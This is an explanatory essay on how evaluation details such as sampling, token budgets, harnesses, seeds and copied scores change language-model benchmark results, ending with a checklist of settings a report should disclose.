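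How an evaluator chooses among a model's attempts can affect the score as much as the number of attempts. Codex-S scored 33 points lower on HumanEval when evaluators chose one of its 100 samples using the model's own probabilities instead of the benchmark's tests. A table that listed only "100 samples" would omit the selection method, which is more important here.

An output limit can be too small without anyone noticing. *Assessing Small Language Models for Code Generation* (2025) limited most of its tasks to 512 tokens and raised the limit to 2,048 for benchmarks that needed more. These limits work for models that write the program immediately, but they are too small for a reasoning model that another paper adds to the table under the same limits.

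A fair comparison can require different rules for extracting code from different models' outputs. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* looks first for a marked code block and then for model-specific markers, such as the PYTHON tags that CodeLlama uses. A single rule for all models would have counted correct CodeLlama programs as failures because of their formatting. The fallback is therefore fairer, provided that every model that needs one has one.

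Hochlehnert and colleagues compared two evaluation programs that can differ in their prompt templates and in how they extract answers. On AIME 2024, the model S1.1-7B scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other, while a second model scored 26.6% with both. The scores average three runs of 30 problems, so the difference for S1.1-7B is four answers out of 90 and could be due to chance.

The last inequality comes from scores copied from earlier evaluations. *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025), a report on the model Mify-Coder, says that all models had a consistent decoding strategy "to ensure fair comparison", but a note under its results says that "reported benchmark scores were prioritised for inclusion". A copied score reflects the prompt, decoder and budget of the original evaluation, so the consistent strategy can't have covered those entries.

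Copying a published score is safer when the original report gives its settings and averages enough runs. For example, copying the AIME 2024 scores that Wen and colleagues reproduced would have introduced little error.

Scores reported under the same benchmark name can come from different tests. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software issues, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses only the 484 that work on its own systems. A model that solved 400 of the 500, or 80%, could score anywhere from 79.3% to 82.6% on those 484. In February 2026, Epoch AI also made a major upgrade to its scaffold, the software through which a model reads files and runs commands, so scores from before and after the upgrade aren't directly comparable.

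A model can also change while keeping the same name. In *Underreported HumanEval Scores?*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, VaibhavSahai reported that a Microsoft model scored 72% after a June update, compared with 64.6% on a public leaderboard. The new run used temperature 0 and a limit of 2,048 tokens. The model solved 12 more tasks in that run, which may be due to the update, a difference in set-up, or both.

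### How much the details move a score

Two studies from 2025 measured such effects directly, but neither tested code. Hochlehnert and colleagues used three sets of mathematics problems and nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Zhu, Sun and colleagues concentrated on four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and used AIME mathematics problems and GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

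| What changed | Size of the effect, in points | Subject | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed, single runs | 5 to 15 | Mathematics | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | Up to 15 | Mathematics | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | Up to 8 | Mathematics | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Computer cluster | Up to 8 | Mathematics | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
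| Order of the answer options | Mostly above 5 | Science | Zhu, Sun and colleagues |
| Version of the AIME dataset | Up to 3.9 | Mathematics | Zhu, Sun and colleagues |
| Instruction before or after the question | Under 2 | Mathematics | Zhu, Sun and colleagues |
| Number of GPUs sharing the model | Under 2 | Mathematics and science | Zhu, Sun and colleagues |
| Nothing (an exact repeat) | Up to 1.4 | Mathematics and science | Zhu, Sun and colleagues |

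Hochlehnert and colleagues call the figures for seeds standard deviations, but the standard deviation of a score on 30 independent problems can't exceed 9.1 points, so the 15 points must be the distance between the best and worst of 20 runs. The temperature and top-p ranges both include zero, which amounts to greedy decoding, so loops may explain part of the effects of these two settings. Higher temperatures generally gave better scores on these models.

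Uneven conditions have affected published results. The makers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10 to 15% on several mathematics benchmarks from further training. When Hochlehnert and colleagues gave every model suitable settings and averaged ten runs on AIME 2024, the three Open-RS models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, while the model they were all trained from scored 28.7%. DeepScaleR, trained from the same model, still scored clearly higher, at 37.0%.

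In the second study, Zhu, Sun and colleagues put the correct answer first in every GPQA question of their standard set-up. With this order, all four models scored 2.2 to 6.5 points above DeepSeek's official results. A developer who tested a new model this way and copied DeepSeek's figures for comparison might report a gain of several points without having improved anything.

They also give a rule for how many runs an evaluator needs. To keep the average within ε points of its true value at a chosen level of confidence, the number of runs N must satisfy

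N ≥ (z · s / ε)²

where s is the standard deviation between runs and z is 1.645 for 90% confidence. For a margin of one point, the smallest model needed 93 runs on AIME 2024, which implies that s was about 5.9. The 14-billion-parameter model needed only 14 on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions.

The formula also applies to code. If sampling gives a standard deviation of 2.5 points on HumanEval, an evaluator needs 17 runs for the same precision. On BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 tasks, three runs would be enough if the mix of easy and uncertain tasks were the same.

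The sizes in the table shouldn't be carried over to code in the same way. Programming tasks have no answer options to reorder, and the main code benchmarks have far more than 30 tasks. Temperature can affect code scores more, and in the opposite direction, as it did for Llama-3-8B, which scored lower with sampling. The extended tests in EvalPlus are a close counterpart to dataset versions.

### The case for testing a model at its best

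Hardly anyone uses a model under a benchmark's neutral conditions. People who want working software choose settings that suit the model, and they want to know how well it performs with those settings. An evaluator who insists on identical settings for every model may therefore fail to measure the performance these users care about.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) makes this argument about a set of small puzzle games. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the games, tested every model through the same plain harness, the software that passes moves and replies between the model and the game. That harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, as it does in its own products. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the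 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize replied that standard conditions without provider-specific features keep the comparison fair. The dispute was also about whether the shared harness was neutral. It may have relied on an older style of interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had.

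By September 2026 ARC Prize was reporting both kinds of score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results and total costs for the private games:

| Reasoning effort | Same harness for every model | Harness with the provider's features |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
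| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

More effort seems to more than triple the score with the shared harness but makes almost no difference with the provider's features, so even a conclusion about one model's effort levels can depend on the harness. ARC Prize uses one column to compare models through the same minimal interface and the other to show how well a model does with the tools its provider built for it.

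These are games, and the two features can't affect scores on a benchmark like HumanEval, where the model replies once and has no earlier moves to remember. They could well matter for agents that edit software over many steps. Vals AI gives every model on SWE-bench the same minimal harness with a single tool, the command line, because labs test their own models in different ways. This makes its scores comparable, but a model may do better inside the coding product its maker built around it.

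Testing a model at its best is fair only if every competitor gets the same chance. OpenAI's 38.3% shows what its model could do, but comparing it with rivals' scores from the plain harness would be unfair in a different way. A model's best performance should also be something a user could achieve. That rules out settings an evaluator found by trying dozens of combinations on the test tasks, and it rules out using the benchmark's hidden tests to choose among 100 programs.

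### What a report has to state

Other people can compare a coding score with their own if the report gives:

- the exact version of the model, the date of the test, and whether reasoning was on and at what effort level
- the version of the benchmark, the number of tasks and the set of tests
- the full prompt, including any examples and any reasoning that another model wrote
- the temperature, top-p and other decoding values, or a note that the provider hides them
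- the number of attempts per task, and how several attempts became one answer or one score
- the output budget, whether it includes reasoning, and how many replies reached it
- the harness and extraction script, and how they treat refusals
- the tokens or money spent per task, failures included
- the source of every score that the authors copied
- the result on each task in each run, so that others can make a paired comparison
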